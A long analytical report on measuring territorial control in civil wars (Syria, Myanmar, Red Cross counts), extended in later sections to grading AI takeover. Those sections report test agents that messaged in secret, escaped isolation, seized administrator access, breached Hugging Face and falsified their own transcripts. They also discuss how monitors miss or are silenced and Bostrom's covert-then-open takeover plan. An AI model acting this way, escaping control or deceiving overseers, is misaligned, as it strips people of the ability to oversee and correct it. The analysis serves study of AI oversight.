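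Israel's own area is small. It has occupied most of the Golan Heights since 1967. After Assad fell, it declared the 1974 buffer-zone agreement void and moved troops into the UN zone and beyond, as Arab News' *Israeli forces blow up minefield and barracks in southern Syria* reports. Tsurkov puts the land at under 1 percent of Syria and says Israel took the Syrian side of Mount Hermon without resistance. She reports that the two governments have settled most terms of a security agreement, but that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, insists on keeping troops there. In November 2026 they had still not signed it.

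The new government took control of the coast, where many of Assad's supporters lived, in December 2024. PolGeoNow noted soon afterwards that Russia still had its bases there. According to ACLED, former soldiers and loyalists formed militias that attacked the new authorities, particularly in this region. Even so, EUAA does not list the coast as outside government control in either November 2025 or February 2026. Parts of it may have fitted zone 2, where the government is dominant but its enemies are active in secret.

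Events on the coast also showed that the government had limited control over its own side. In March 2025, armed men carried out mass killings there, and EUAA reports that former Syrian National Army groups in the new army were among those implicated. President Ahmed al-Sharaa had only "relatively limited" control over several of these units. Most former rebel factions had joined the army largely intact and kept their own command structures. A map that shows the whole new army in one colour therefore overstates the president's control.

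### What 8 December dates

The date correctly marks the end of Assad's rule. Officials and soldiers in every area he still held depended on one government in Damascus, so their chain of command could break everywhere at about the same time. Al-Sharaa's government could take over the ministries in Damascus quickly, but had to establish its authority over the SDF, the Druze militias and its own allies one by one.

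The new government did not rule all of Syria on 8 December, and it has not done so at any date since. When Abdi made his announcement in August 2026, the merger in the north-east was still unfinished. Even a complete merger would leave Suwayda city and the Israeli-held land outside the government's control. Assad had not ruled the whole country either, so people in different places would date the change of ruler differently. Most of the city of Aleppo changed hands about a week before Assad fell, while the new government took over Raqqa more than a year after his fall and had still not taken over Suwayda city by late October 2026.

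## Adding local ratings into one figure: Myanmar and the Red Cross count

To date the change of ruler in a country such as Syria, someone has to choose how to add up the local ratings and how large the total must be before the country counts as taken. Either choice can change the date by years.

### The control share

Give each district a rating *r* for insurgent control, from 0 (zone 1) to 1 (zone 5). Then give it a weight *w*, such as its share of the country's people or land, so that all the weights add up to 1. The insurgents' control share is

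S = (w₁ × r₁) + (w₂ × r₂) + … + (wₙ × rₙ)

The completion date is the first day on which S passes a chosen threshold and stays above it. Here is an invented country with five districts:

| District | Insurgent rating | Share of people | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0 | 40% | 5% |
| Second | 0.25 | 20% | 15% |
| Third | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 10% | 30% |
| Fifth | 1 | 10% | 30% |

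The insurgents' share is 32.5 percent when districts are weighted by population, 66.25 percent when they are weighted by area, and exactly 50 percent when they are weighted equally. If the threshold for taking the country is 50 percent, the insurgents have already taken it by area but are far from doing so by population.

Suppose the insurgents advance by one zone a year in every district they can reach. Their share by area was 42.5 percent a year ago, so the completion date by area is this year. Their share by population will be 55 percent next year, so the completion date by population is next year. If each step took five years, the two dates would be five years apart.

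If the capital fell completely tomorrow and nothing else changed, the shares would jump to 72.5 percent by population and 71.25 percent by area, so the choice of weights would hardly affect the figure. The 50 percent dates would still differ, because the share by area had passed that threshold earlier, but both shares would pass 70 percent on the same day. When the rest of a government's territory falls within days of its capital, as Assad's did, every choice of weight and threshold gives nearly the same date.

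The ratings also assume that the steps between zones are equal. If dominant control is nearly as good as full control, the ratings might be 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, which changes the shares only slightly, to 31 percent by population and 68.5 percent by area. The shares change much more depending on how contested zones are counted. They are 10 and 30 percent if only full insurgent control counts, and 60 and 95 percent if every district where insurgents have any control counts in full.

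### Myanmar by land and by people

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi on 1 February 2021 and put down peaceful protests with lethal force. Many of its opponents then took up arms. The military government, usually called the junta, is the incumbent. The insurgents include new militias called People's Defence Forces, many of them under a rival National Unity Government (NUG), and much older ethnic armies.

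The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar, a group of human rights experts, placed each of the country's 330 townships in one of eight categories of control as of March 2024 (*Effective Control in Myanmar 2024 Update*, 2024). It consulted local contacts, journalists and mapping specialists. The categories range from stable junta control to full resistance control. Some of those in between describe different arrangements rather than different amounts of control, such as rule by a pro-junta militia or a ceasefire that gives the junta conditional access. Averaging the categories as numbers from 1 to 8 would therefore make little sense.

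Townships under stable junta control had 14 percent of the land but 32 percent of the people. Townships where the resistance had at least about 90 percent control had 34 percent of the land but 12 percent of the people. The shares differ because ethnic armies hold the periphery and the regime holds the centre, as Crisis Group describes it.

Counting resistance townships as 1, stable junta townships as 0 and everything in between as a half gives the resistance a rough control share of 60 percent by area and 40 percent by population. Its share stays above 50 percent by area and below 50 percent by population for any average rating of the in-between townships from one third to two thirds.

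The trend over time also depended on whether control was weighted by land, population or number of townships. The council's *Just 17pc of territory in Myanmar under stable junta control* (2022) gave the junta a larger share of the land in September 2022 than it had in 2024. But by 2024 the share of people under stable junta control had risen from 21 to 32 percent, and the number of townships in that category had also risen. The army was losing large rural areas while tightening its hold on small, crowded ones. In Yangon, the largest city, the number of townships under its stable control rose from 11 to 30.

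Headline figures for the resistance are even easier to misread. In 2022, Aliran, a Malaysian rights group, reported the council's finding that the NUG and resistance organisations had effective control over 52 percent of the territory. The council found that the resistance gained ground throughout the period, but the lower figure for 2024, 34 percent, makes it look as if the resistance had suffered a heavy defeat. The 34 percent covers only townships at the far end of the scale.

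The council's population data are also out of date, since they come from the 2014 census and at least 2.7 million people have fled their homes inside Myanmar since the coup. The council campaigns for other countries to recognise the NUG, which gives it a reason to emphasise the junta's weakness. It counts the United Wa State Party as part of the resistance even though the party has a ceasefire with the junta.

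### Smaller units

The BBC's *Soldier-spies in Myanmar help pro-democracy rebels make crucial gains* reports a separate study of more than 14,000 village groups between February and November 2024. Researchers questioned several sources about each group, including at least one person with no official tie to either side, and gave that person's account priority when sources disagreed. They rated a group as military-controlled if the army was present and local administration worked normally, and as resistance-controlled if the army was largely absent and had carried out no ground operations there for more than three months. They rated it as contested if the army was present but had limited control, including where opposition forces could enter and leave.

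The BBC study found that the army fully controlled 21 percent of the territory and that resistance groups and ethnic armies controlled 42 percent. That left at most 37 percent contested, compared with 52 percent in the council's in-between categories. Smaller units would produce this difference even if control had not changed, because fewer of them contain both an army-held town and resistance-held villages. But the BBC study also left out forest areas, which are administered differently, and the war continued while its researchers were working, so the difference can't be attributed to unit size alone.

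If half the area of contested village groups is credited to the resistance, its share by area in the BBC study is about 60 percent, the same as in the council's study. The match is partly luck, because the studies differ in date and coverage, but it suggests that their results differ less on who was winning than the junta's shares of 14 and 21 percent imply.

No single insurgent group held close to 60 percent. The council notes that the resistance doesn't operate as one bloc and that no group has power over the state as a whole. BTI, an index of political change, reports that the NUG claimed full control of 95 townships in January 2025, or 29 percent of the country's townships. Adding up the areas held by every armed group that opposes the junta shows how much the junta has lost, but not how close any other group is to replacing it.

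### Has anyone passed the threshold?

The army has recovered some ground since 2024. It has had the upper hand since mid-2025, after ceasefires brokered by China and a wave of conscription, according to Associated Press' *Myanmar military recaptures 2 strategic border towns from ethnic militias* (2026). In May 2026 state media announced that the army had recaptured Tonzang, near India, and Mawtaung, a trading town on the Thai border. But the resistance still held or contested most of the land it had seized since the coup, according to Zsombor's *Vyhrává myanmarská armáda občanskou válku?* (2026).

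The most recent national estimates are hard to compare with the older ones. SWP (2026), a research institute in Berlin, estimated in February that the junta controlled about 30–40 percent of the country. If that includes places the army only partly controls, much of the apparent increase from the BBC's 21 percent could come from a broader definition of control. A few months later Thakuria, in *After Half a Decade, Myanmar Civil War in Stalemate*, estimated that the resistance controlled or contested up to 80 percent of the country, which leaves as little as 20 percent under undisputed army control. Both estimates can be right if some contested places count towards each side's total.

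| Estimate | Date | Measured by | Junta | In between | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Advisory Council for Myanmar | March 2024 | Land | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Special Advisory Council for Myanmar | March 2024 | People | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| BBC | February–November 2024 | Land, without forest areas | 21% | Up to 37% | 42% |
| NUG claim, in BTI | January 2025 | Townships | – | – | 29%, NUG only |
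| SWP | February 2026 | "The country" | 30–40% | – | – |
| Thakuria | Mid-2026 | "The country" | – | – | Up to 80%, including contested places |

Old figures also stay in use. In April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil War in Myanmar* still gave the BBC's figures of 21 and 42 percent, though the army had been advancing for almost a year.

Even an up-to-date township rating could mislead. An analyst who rates townships by who holds the main town would have moved all of Tonzang, in Chin State, to the junta's side when the army retook it. State media published photographs of soldiers outside the township's administrative office. The army has retaken several towns in Chin State, but according to a resistance body quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Struggles to Establish Control in Chin State*, resistance groups still control the vast majority of the territory. Both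 accounts come from interested parties, but they are compatible if the army holds the towns and little else.

If local ratings are weighted by land and 50 percent counts as taking the country, the insurgents had taken Myanmar by March 2024. That describes the country poorly, because the junta still held the capital and most large cities, and its leader became president in 2026 after elections that many countries rejected as a sham. Weighting by population gives a more sensible answer in this case, that the insurgents had not taken Myanmar, but it can understate the importance of strategic towns. Insurgents captured Lashio in 2024, which Radio Free Asia's *After 2024 setbacks, junta forces now control less than half of Myanmar* (2024) describes as a regional capital and a gateway to China. Only about 130,000 of Myanmar's 55 million people live there, so its capture adds less than a quarter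 of a percentage point to the insurgents' share. Weighting by border townships would go to the other extreme, because the junta had stable control of only one of the 51 in March 2024.

Requiring the share to stay above the threshold also means that nobody can confirm the date until much later. If the army keeps advancing, the resistance share by area may fall back below 50 percent, and the supposed completion date of 2024 would no longer count.

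International law also has a threshold for counting a body as a de facto government, though not a numerical one. The council used criteria from a 1923 arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. The body must control at least some of the territory and be able to run the functions of government. The population must also submit to it, willingly or not, and its rule must show signs of lasting. The council concluded that the junta failed this test. The first criterion requires control of only some territory, and the junta arguably met it with a third of the population under stable control, so the conclusion depends mostly on the other criteria, which are harder to judge from a map.

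### The Red Cross count

In November 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) announced that, worldwide, *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025). Of these, 74 million lived in areas fully controlled by armed groups and 130 million in contested areas. In Afghanistan, analysts could compare shares by population with shares by district, but the ICRC publishes no equivalent count by area.

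*Engaging armed groups at the International Committee of the Red Cross* gives the fullest account of the method. The ICRC sends every delegation a survey each year, mainly to improve its dealings with armed groups. An area is under full control if an armed group has exclusive political and security control there, even if the government still runs schools or clinics. It is contested if the group's control is disputed. According to the article, front lines move quickly and population figures for some of these places are approximate. The ICRC keeps the results for individual countries confidential to protect its dealings with both sides.

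"Armed group" is also broader than "insurgent" because it includes criminal organisations. According to Bamber-Zryd's *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (2025), 35 million of the 204 million people live in the Americas, nearly all of them in contested areas.

The total of 204 million counts a person in a contested area the same as a person under full armed-group control. Counting each person in a contested area as half would give 139 million. The ICRC's publications also use "contested" in more than one sense. In *Navigating violence*, Claire and Bamber-Zryd (2025) use "contested territories" for all the areas where the more than 200 million people live, including areas that armed groups fully control.

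| Year | Full control (millions) | Contested (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50–60 | About 100 | 150–160 |
| 2022 | 64 | 111 | 175 |
| 2023 | 64 | 131 | 195 |
| 2024 | 83 | 127 | 210 |
| 2025 | 74 | 130 | 204 |

The figures for 2022 come from Bamber-Zryd (2023), those for 2023 from the ICRC, and those for 2024 from *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2024* (Bamber-Zryd, 2024). According to the November 2025 announcement, the latest total was 30 million higher than in 2021, which implies a 2021 total of about 174 million. The ICRC's estimate in July 2021 was 150–160 million. Either the ICRC later revised that estimate, or the announcement mistakenly used the 2022 total as its baseline, which was almost exactly 174 million.

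Some of the changes in the table reflect the survey rather than the wars. Bamber-Zryd calls the 2024 exercise an operational assessment, not a scientific study, and the ICRC has changed its methods over time. The totals also shift when a group starts or stops being counted as an armed group. In the Near and Middle East, the number of people under full armed-group control fell from 32 million in 2024 to 23 million in 2025. Syria may account for part of this, because HTS became the government in December 2024 and the people it already ruled would have dropped out of the count, but nobody outside the ICRC can check this without country figures.

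Myanmar provides a rough check on the definitions. The council found that 67 percent of the population lived outside stable junta control in March 2024, or about 37 million people if the country has 55 million. The ICRC's 2024 total for all of Asia was only 26 million, which must also cover every other conflict on the continent. The ICRC evidently requires more than regular attacks on junta forces before it calls a place contested, or its estimates for Asia are much too low. Its figure is useful as an order of magnitude, but it can't be combined with national studies that use different definitions.

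### Yes-or-no datasets

Some datasets that compare civil wars across countries record only whether each rebel group holds territory. A researcher can determine this from a few reliable reports, even if nobody rated the war's districts. This measure may be enough to study whether groups with a refuge survive longer than groups without one.

In the ICRC's 2022 figures, the share of entries that count as territorial control depends heavily on how much control is required. Bamber-Zryd sorted 549 entries, counting a group once for each delegation that dealt with it. The group fully controlled territory in 77 entries, contested it in 262 and had none in 210. Full control alone accounts for 14 percent of the entries, and including contested control raises the share to 62 percent.

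A group marked "no" for territory can still have a good deal of power. In 2025, 328 armed groups taxed people, policed them or provided services, but only 230 controlled or contested any territory. At least 98 groups therefore did some governing without holding land.

A yes-or-no column is almost useless for dating a takeover. The insurgents in the five-district example get a "yes" when they first hold the fifth district, and they still have a "yes" when they capture the capital. The Taliban would have had a "yes" every year from 2015 to 2021.

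## What would count as a zone in an AI takeover

If AI control of computers were coded yes or no, the answer would have been "yes" by June 2026, when AI agents (programs that use a computer to carry out tasks step by step) obtained administrator access to a service inside OpenAI, the company running them. AI control of territory would still be coded "no". Neither answer shows how near a takeover is. Grading that requires the same four choices as grading control in a civil war: the unit, the scale, the evidence and the rule for adding up the results.

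Here the incumbents are the people meant to direct AI systems, such as a company's staff or a government's officials, and the insurgents are AI systems acting against those people's will. Zone 1 is full human control and zone 5 is full AI control. Applying Kalyvas's zones to AI is this report's own idea, and parts of the analogy fit badly.

### Existing grades of lost control

AI policy researchers write more often about "loss of control" than about takeover, and they disagree about how much control people must lose for the term to apply. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two official definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The playbook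 mentions a coding system that wiped a company's production database after someone had told it to change nothing, which arguably meets the first definition but not the second.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose three degrees instead. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. To place the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the financial loss. They set the boundary between the first two degrees at a loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from an American assessment of national risks.

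The degrees are supposed to combine severity with persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But the scenarios included little information about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. When the two are plotted, every scenario therefore falls on one diagonal line, and the persistence axis adds no information.

Cost is also a poor guide to control. An AI system that took over a ministry against the minister's will and ran it efficiently might cost the country nothing. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to price, so a takeover that left everyone alive and prosperous wouldn't appear on their graph. The three degrees help a government decide which emergencies to prepare for, but they don't show who controls what.

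*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) comes closer to the idea behind the zones. It applies a point from safety engineering, that a control system can become inadequate long before anything fails. Regular audits and checks on changes to the system can detect that decline. Afghanistan's district ratings had no such check on whether the garrisons could hold.

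### Four kinds of unit

| Unit | Full human control | Parity | Full AI control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre or network | Staff can stop any AI process, and AI systems have only the access staff gave them | Staff and AI systems each get back in after the other removes them | Staff cannot log in or stop anything unless the AI systems allow it | Access records stored elsewhere; surprise shutdown tests |
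| Company | Managers' orders about what to build, run and buy take effect | AI systems block or reverse some orders | AI systems set the company's aims, and managers cannot remove them | What happened to orders that AI systems had reason to resist |
| State function, such as a court or an army | Judges and commanders decide, and their staff obey | Staff obey people on some matters and AI systems on others | Rulings and orders come from AI systems, and human ones have no effect | Whom clerks and soldiers obey when orders conflict |
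| Physical territory | Police and officials move freely and keep AI-directed forces out | Both operate there, and neither can exclude the other | AI-directed machines or people decide who enters, and residents comply | Patrols, checkpoints, taxes, residents' accounts |

Zones 2 and 4 lie between these columns. In zone 2, people can still go everywhere and stop anything they find, but AI systems have some access or organisation that nobody authorised. In zone 4, AI systems are in control, and people get in only occasionally.

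A data centre is the nearest equivalent to a hamlet, because it has clear edges and AI systems operate inside it. But agents could hold every administrator account while guards still held the building and the power switch, so a researcher has to say which layer of control the rating describes. Copying is a bigger problem. Guerrillas driven out of one village have to go somewhere else, whereas the same model can run in ten data centres at once, so a researcher who knows that one has been cleared still knows little about the other nine.

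The choice of unit also depends on the order in which the units would fall. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a path that starts inside an AI company. Agents maintain a hidden presence there, draw in newer and more capable models, weaken the monitoring and eventually run the company. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the company's systems, which could let the agents seize hard power. If takeover followed that path, a map of physical territory would show full human control until nearly the end. Networks and companies are better units for early warning, and state functions are better for judging whether AI systems have gained power over human affairs.

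State functions are the hardest of these to rate in ordinary times, because a judge who signs every ruling an AI system drafts may agree with all of them. An observer can tell whether the judge or the system is in control only by seeing what happens when the judge refuses to sign.

Race's indicator can be adapted to any of these units by naming the event that people are supposed to prevent. Suppose a data centre has a 0.99 chance of getting through a day without an AI system gaining forbidden access. Its chance of getting through thirty days is then 0.74. The probability that an order to stop an AI system will work could stay close to 1 throughout. A data centre in zone 2 does badly only on the first measure, because it has trouble keeping AI systems out but can still remove them.

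People can also lose control of something without an AI system gaining it, which a single scale from human to AI control doesn't allow for. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong aims, from what they call pure malfunctions. If a software fault crashes a power grid, its operators lose control of it, but no AI system takes over.

### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

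In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but they found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table applies the zone criteria to the dates in the technical report OpenAI published in August.

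| Dates | What the agents held | Who removed them | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June–5 July | Administrator access to a service that supplied agents with software | OpenAI, by taking the service offline | 2 |
| 11–13 July | Parts of Hugging Face: 41 servers on which they ran commands, and administrator-level access to some systems | Hugging Face, by cutting off access | 2, perhaps 3 on single machines |
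| 19–20 July | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI, which began removing them on 20 July and rebuilt the cluster | 2, perhaps 3 on single machines |

The agents easily met the criterion of a secret organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents had used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

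But OpenAI's staff were like a garrison that could go anywhere at any hour. On 27 June a security alert led them to the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they decided to act and took the service offline the same day. That fits zone 2, though there is a case for zone 3 on individual machines, where agents could for a time do much of what an administrator could. Zones 4 and 5 would require agents that could keep the staff out, which these agents never came close to doing.

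The service spent a few hours outside the scale altogether. Late on 4 July the agents' own activity overloaded it, and it became unavailable.

How long the episode lasted depends on the unit being classified. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about two days. OpenAI as a company was in zone 2 from around 12 May, when an agent left the first message for other agents, until late July, except for a few days after OpenAI wiped the message board. All courts, armies and territory stayed in zone 1 throughout.

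Both companies regained control of their own systems. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and Dubach says access was cut on 13 July. The defenders' actions may not fully explain the recovery, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

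OpenAI needed longer to return to zone 1. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down, but on 29 July they shut down one more version that they had since identified. Under Kalyvas's rule, a village returns to zone 1 only when the rival's underground has gone completely, so OpenAI could qualify on 29 July at the earliest. The rule makes sense here because on 19 July agents running on a different model had regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

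Cotra, who took part in the independent investigation, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with known cases of AI cheating six months earlier. She was judging how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how willing they were to deceive. In a civil war, this would be like judging how fast an insurgency was organising, which can't be seen on a map of the villages it controls. Her figure can't be a share of control, because AI's share in July was close to zero however machines, companies or people are weighted. It is a warning about what the next group of agents might attempt, and it doesn't conflict with a rating of zone 2.

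The agents that attacked Hugging Face had narrow aims. Most were looking for information that would help them fool the automated scorer of their test. Raters can ignore motive when they judge control, but a takeover requires lasting power over human affairs, and these agents had neither sought nor gained it.

### Records that agents can change

A South Vietnamese district chief could mislead his American adviser but couldn't rewrite the adviser's notebook. AI agents may be able to alter the records that people use to check on them. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. The investigators also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe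 as often unreliable.

The human sources have interests too. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR, the research organisation where two of them work, took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigation covered events up to 13 July and left out the clean-up, so the account of how OpenAI regained control is OpenAI's own, much like a district chief's report on his own district. But that account includes facts that embarrass OpenAI, such as the decision of 27 June, which makes it more believable.

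Better evidence would come from records stored where the agents cannot reach them, and from tests that would rarely be possible with a guerrilla army. For example, a company could order the shutdown of a randomly chosen group of agents every week, without warning, and have outsiders check whether the agents stopped.

### Work that people can take back

In August 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic used a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, so the figure is not a control share of 0.26. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

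The scale shows who does the work, but control depends on whether people can reassign or stop that work. A village guarded by a militia that obeys the government is under government control, even if no soldier ever goes there. Similarly, a company where AI leads 5 percent of the research, but some AI agents have access that nobody can revoke, has lost more control than one where AI leads 90 percent and managers can halt it within the hour.

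Being able to stop is also different from being willing to. If managers see a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, they should accept a stoppage that costs $50 million, because the expected loss is $100 million. Once they depend on AI so heavily that stopping costs $300 million, they will carry on, even though the off switch still works. An outsider who sees them carry on can't tell whether they have lost the ability to stop. After the July incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as it explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That is good evidence that the company could still withdraw work from AI at the time, at what it called significant cost.

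Delegation starts to affect control when people hand over supervision. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of those. Anthropic's staff can take work away from Claude, but they depend on automated systems to detect when they should. A measure of control would therefore need to include how often those systems miss something, which a count of blocked actions does not show.

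### Adding up the units

The control share works fairly well for villages because each has its own garrison. Computers depend on each other much more. If AI systems control one of a country's 1,000 data centres, their share by simple count is 0.1 percent. But if that data centre trains the models that run in 600 others, the AI systems could secretly alter the training and gain influence over those 600 as well, without another break-in. The 600 would still be rated as fully under human control.

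Weighting each data centre by how many others rely on it would help, but nobody knows those dependencies. Rating the four kinds of unit separately and borrowing the "veto" from the Vietnam ratings would be safer. A failed shutdown test would then rule out zone 1, however strong the other evidence for it.

A total for "AI" would also treat every system as part of one side. OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the main message board, and some of those refused to take part in the attack. As with Myanmar's armed groups, we couldn't tell from the total whether any one group of AI systems was close to taking over.

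### What quiet would mean

In Kalyvas's theory, a village without killings may be in zone 1, 3 or 5. A company without recorded AI incidents is similarly hard to classify. A company under full AI control could plausibly have none, since the systems running it would meet little resistance and could edit its records. Cotra notes that the July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but she expects that later groups could hide their actions better.

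It is harder to justify expecting quiet at parity, when people and AI are evenly matched. Kalyvas attributes that quiet in civil wars to informers' fear of retaliation. The closest equivalents to informers are monitoring programs, employees and dissenting agents. A monitoring program has no family to protect, and an employee who reports an agent may worry about her manager's reaction, but that worry doesn't peak at parity. OpenAI quotes several agents that called the attack unethical and declined to join. Some objected on the message board, where hundreds of attackers could read their objections, and some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. Greek villagers at parity would hardly have dared to do anything comparable.

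The second part of the mechanism is also weaker. An armed side that can't identify the guilty holds back for fear of driving people to its rival. OpenAI could shut down every agent running on a model, guilty or not, and a stopped agent can't change sides. Doing so hurt OpenAI's own research, so a company can act on much poorer information than an army can.

Mutual deterrence might still keep parity quiet. If people could shut down an AI system only by suffering ruinous harm, and the system could do great damage first, both might hold back, as nuclear powers do. But that fear would restrain the two sides themselves, and it would work only if people knew about the threat, so their silence would be a deliberate choice.

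OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' reasoning, raised no alerts before July because they weren't running on these tests. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

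How much a quiet month proves therefore depends on who was watching. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that agents have a hidden presence in a company, and that a month without one is quiet 95 percent of the time. If nobody is monitoring, a month with hidden agents is also quiet 95 percent of the time, and the estimate stays at 10 percent. If monitors would catch the agents in four months out of five, a quiet month lowers it to

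(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.023

or about 2 percent. If the agents can also silence the monitors, the estimate goes back towards 10 percent, and the company's records look the same in both cases.

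## Whether AI would take control by degrees or all at once

Researchers have argued both that AI would take control all at once and that it would do so by degrees, and several now expect a mixture. If AI agents hid until they could win, records would contain little sign of trouble before the day they acted. If AI systems instead took over people's work one job at a time, the change would be visible in statistics over years, perhaps without any single day on which AI took control.

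### Losing influence job by job

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest case for a loss of control by degrees in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems cannot run without people. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and a government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

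These reasons weaken once AI does the work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and so can ignore their taxpayers. No AI system has to plan this, because companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. Fixing one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on the government for that income when it no longer needs their work or taxes.

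People might grow richer even as they lose control, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people control economic activity worth 95 and AI systems control activity worth 5. Each year the human part grows by 5 percent and the AI part doubles. After ten years people are 63 percent richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 95 to 3 percent. It drops below half in the fifth year and below a tenth in the eighth, without any particular event marking either change.

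Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a similar decline. AI systems would get better at achieving whatever can be measured, such as lower reported crime, and worse at achieving what people actually want, such as safety. He thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong.

### Whether that would be a takeover

People would consent to much of this, at least one step at a time, so it might not count as a takeover against their will. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that everyone would lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Ordinary people would lose their wages and much of their political influence. But the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would keep their power and end up ruling, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of any danger.

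Davidson therefore thinks a gradual loss of control by everyone depends on misaligned AI. He also doubts that mild misalignment would last for years while millions of AI systems worked on the problem. Either the systems would be good enough to help solve it, or they would sabotage the work, and sabotage is the more familiar kind of takeover risk. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. His notes are rough and came from a couple of days' work.

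His argument is convincing about who would own things but less convincing about AI advisers. Christiano imagined advisers that manipulate investors into thinking their money is changing the world, and such an investor would sincerely say he was in charge.

The difference between consent and control appears only when people want something back. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Their attempts to respond fail for the same reason. To the public this would look like a takeover on a particular day, but the leaders had lost control earlier without knowing it.

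Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in gradual scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects some people to organise against AI, others to organise in its defence, and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so that trends stall or reverse. Civil wars support his view that trends can reverse. Myanmar's army, for example, lost ground for years and then recovered some of it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries that hold back will fall behind. Resistance could still succeed, however, if the leading countries held back together.

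Jedlička adds that a sudden break could come before AI is very powerful, because people act on what they expect it to do. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers expect a bank to fail, withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. A closer comparison is the Afghan garrisons that surrendered in 2021 because they expected the government to fall.

### A decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the main concept for the single-date view in *Superintelligence* (2014). A side has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the whole world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary, gives his takeover scenario in four phases:

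1. Researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself.
2. The AI takes over most of that work and quickly becomes far more capable.
3. It makes its plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

Outsiders would see only the start of the fourth phase, so that is the date they would record.

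A side with a large advantage doesn't always use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many restraints on people would not apply to an AI. One is that people dislike betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that valued its second million computers as much as its first would take that bet if it had a 51 percent chance of winning. But an AI could also have cautious preferences, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show which kind of AI developers will build.

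Even an AI that liked such bets would wait while its odds were improving quickly. Waiting another month makes sense if

(chance of success next month) × (chance of staying undetected until then) > chance of success now

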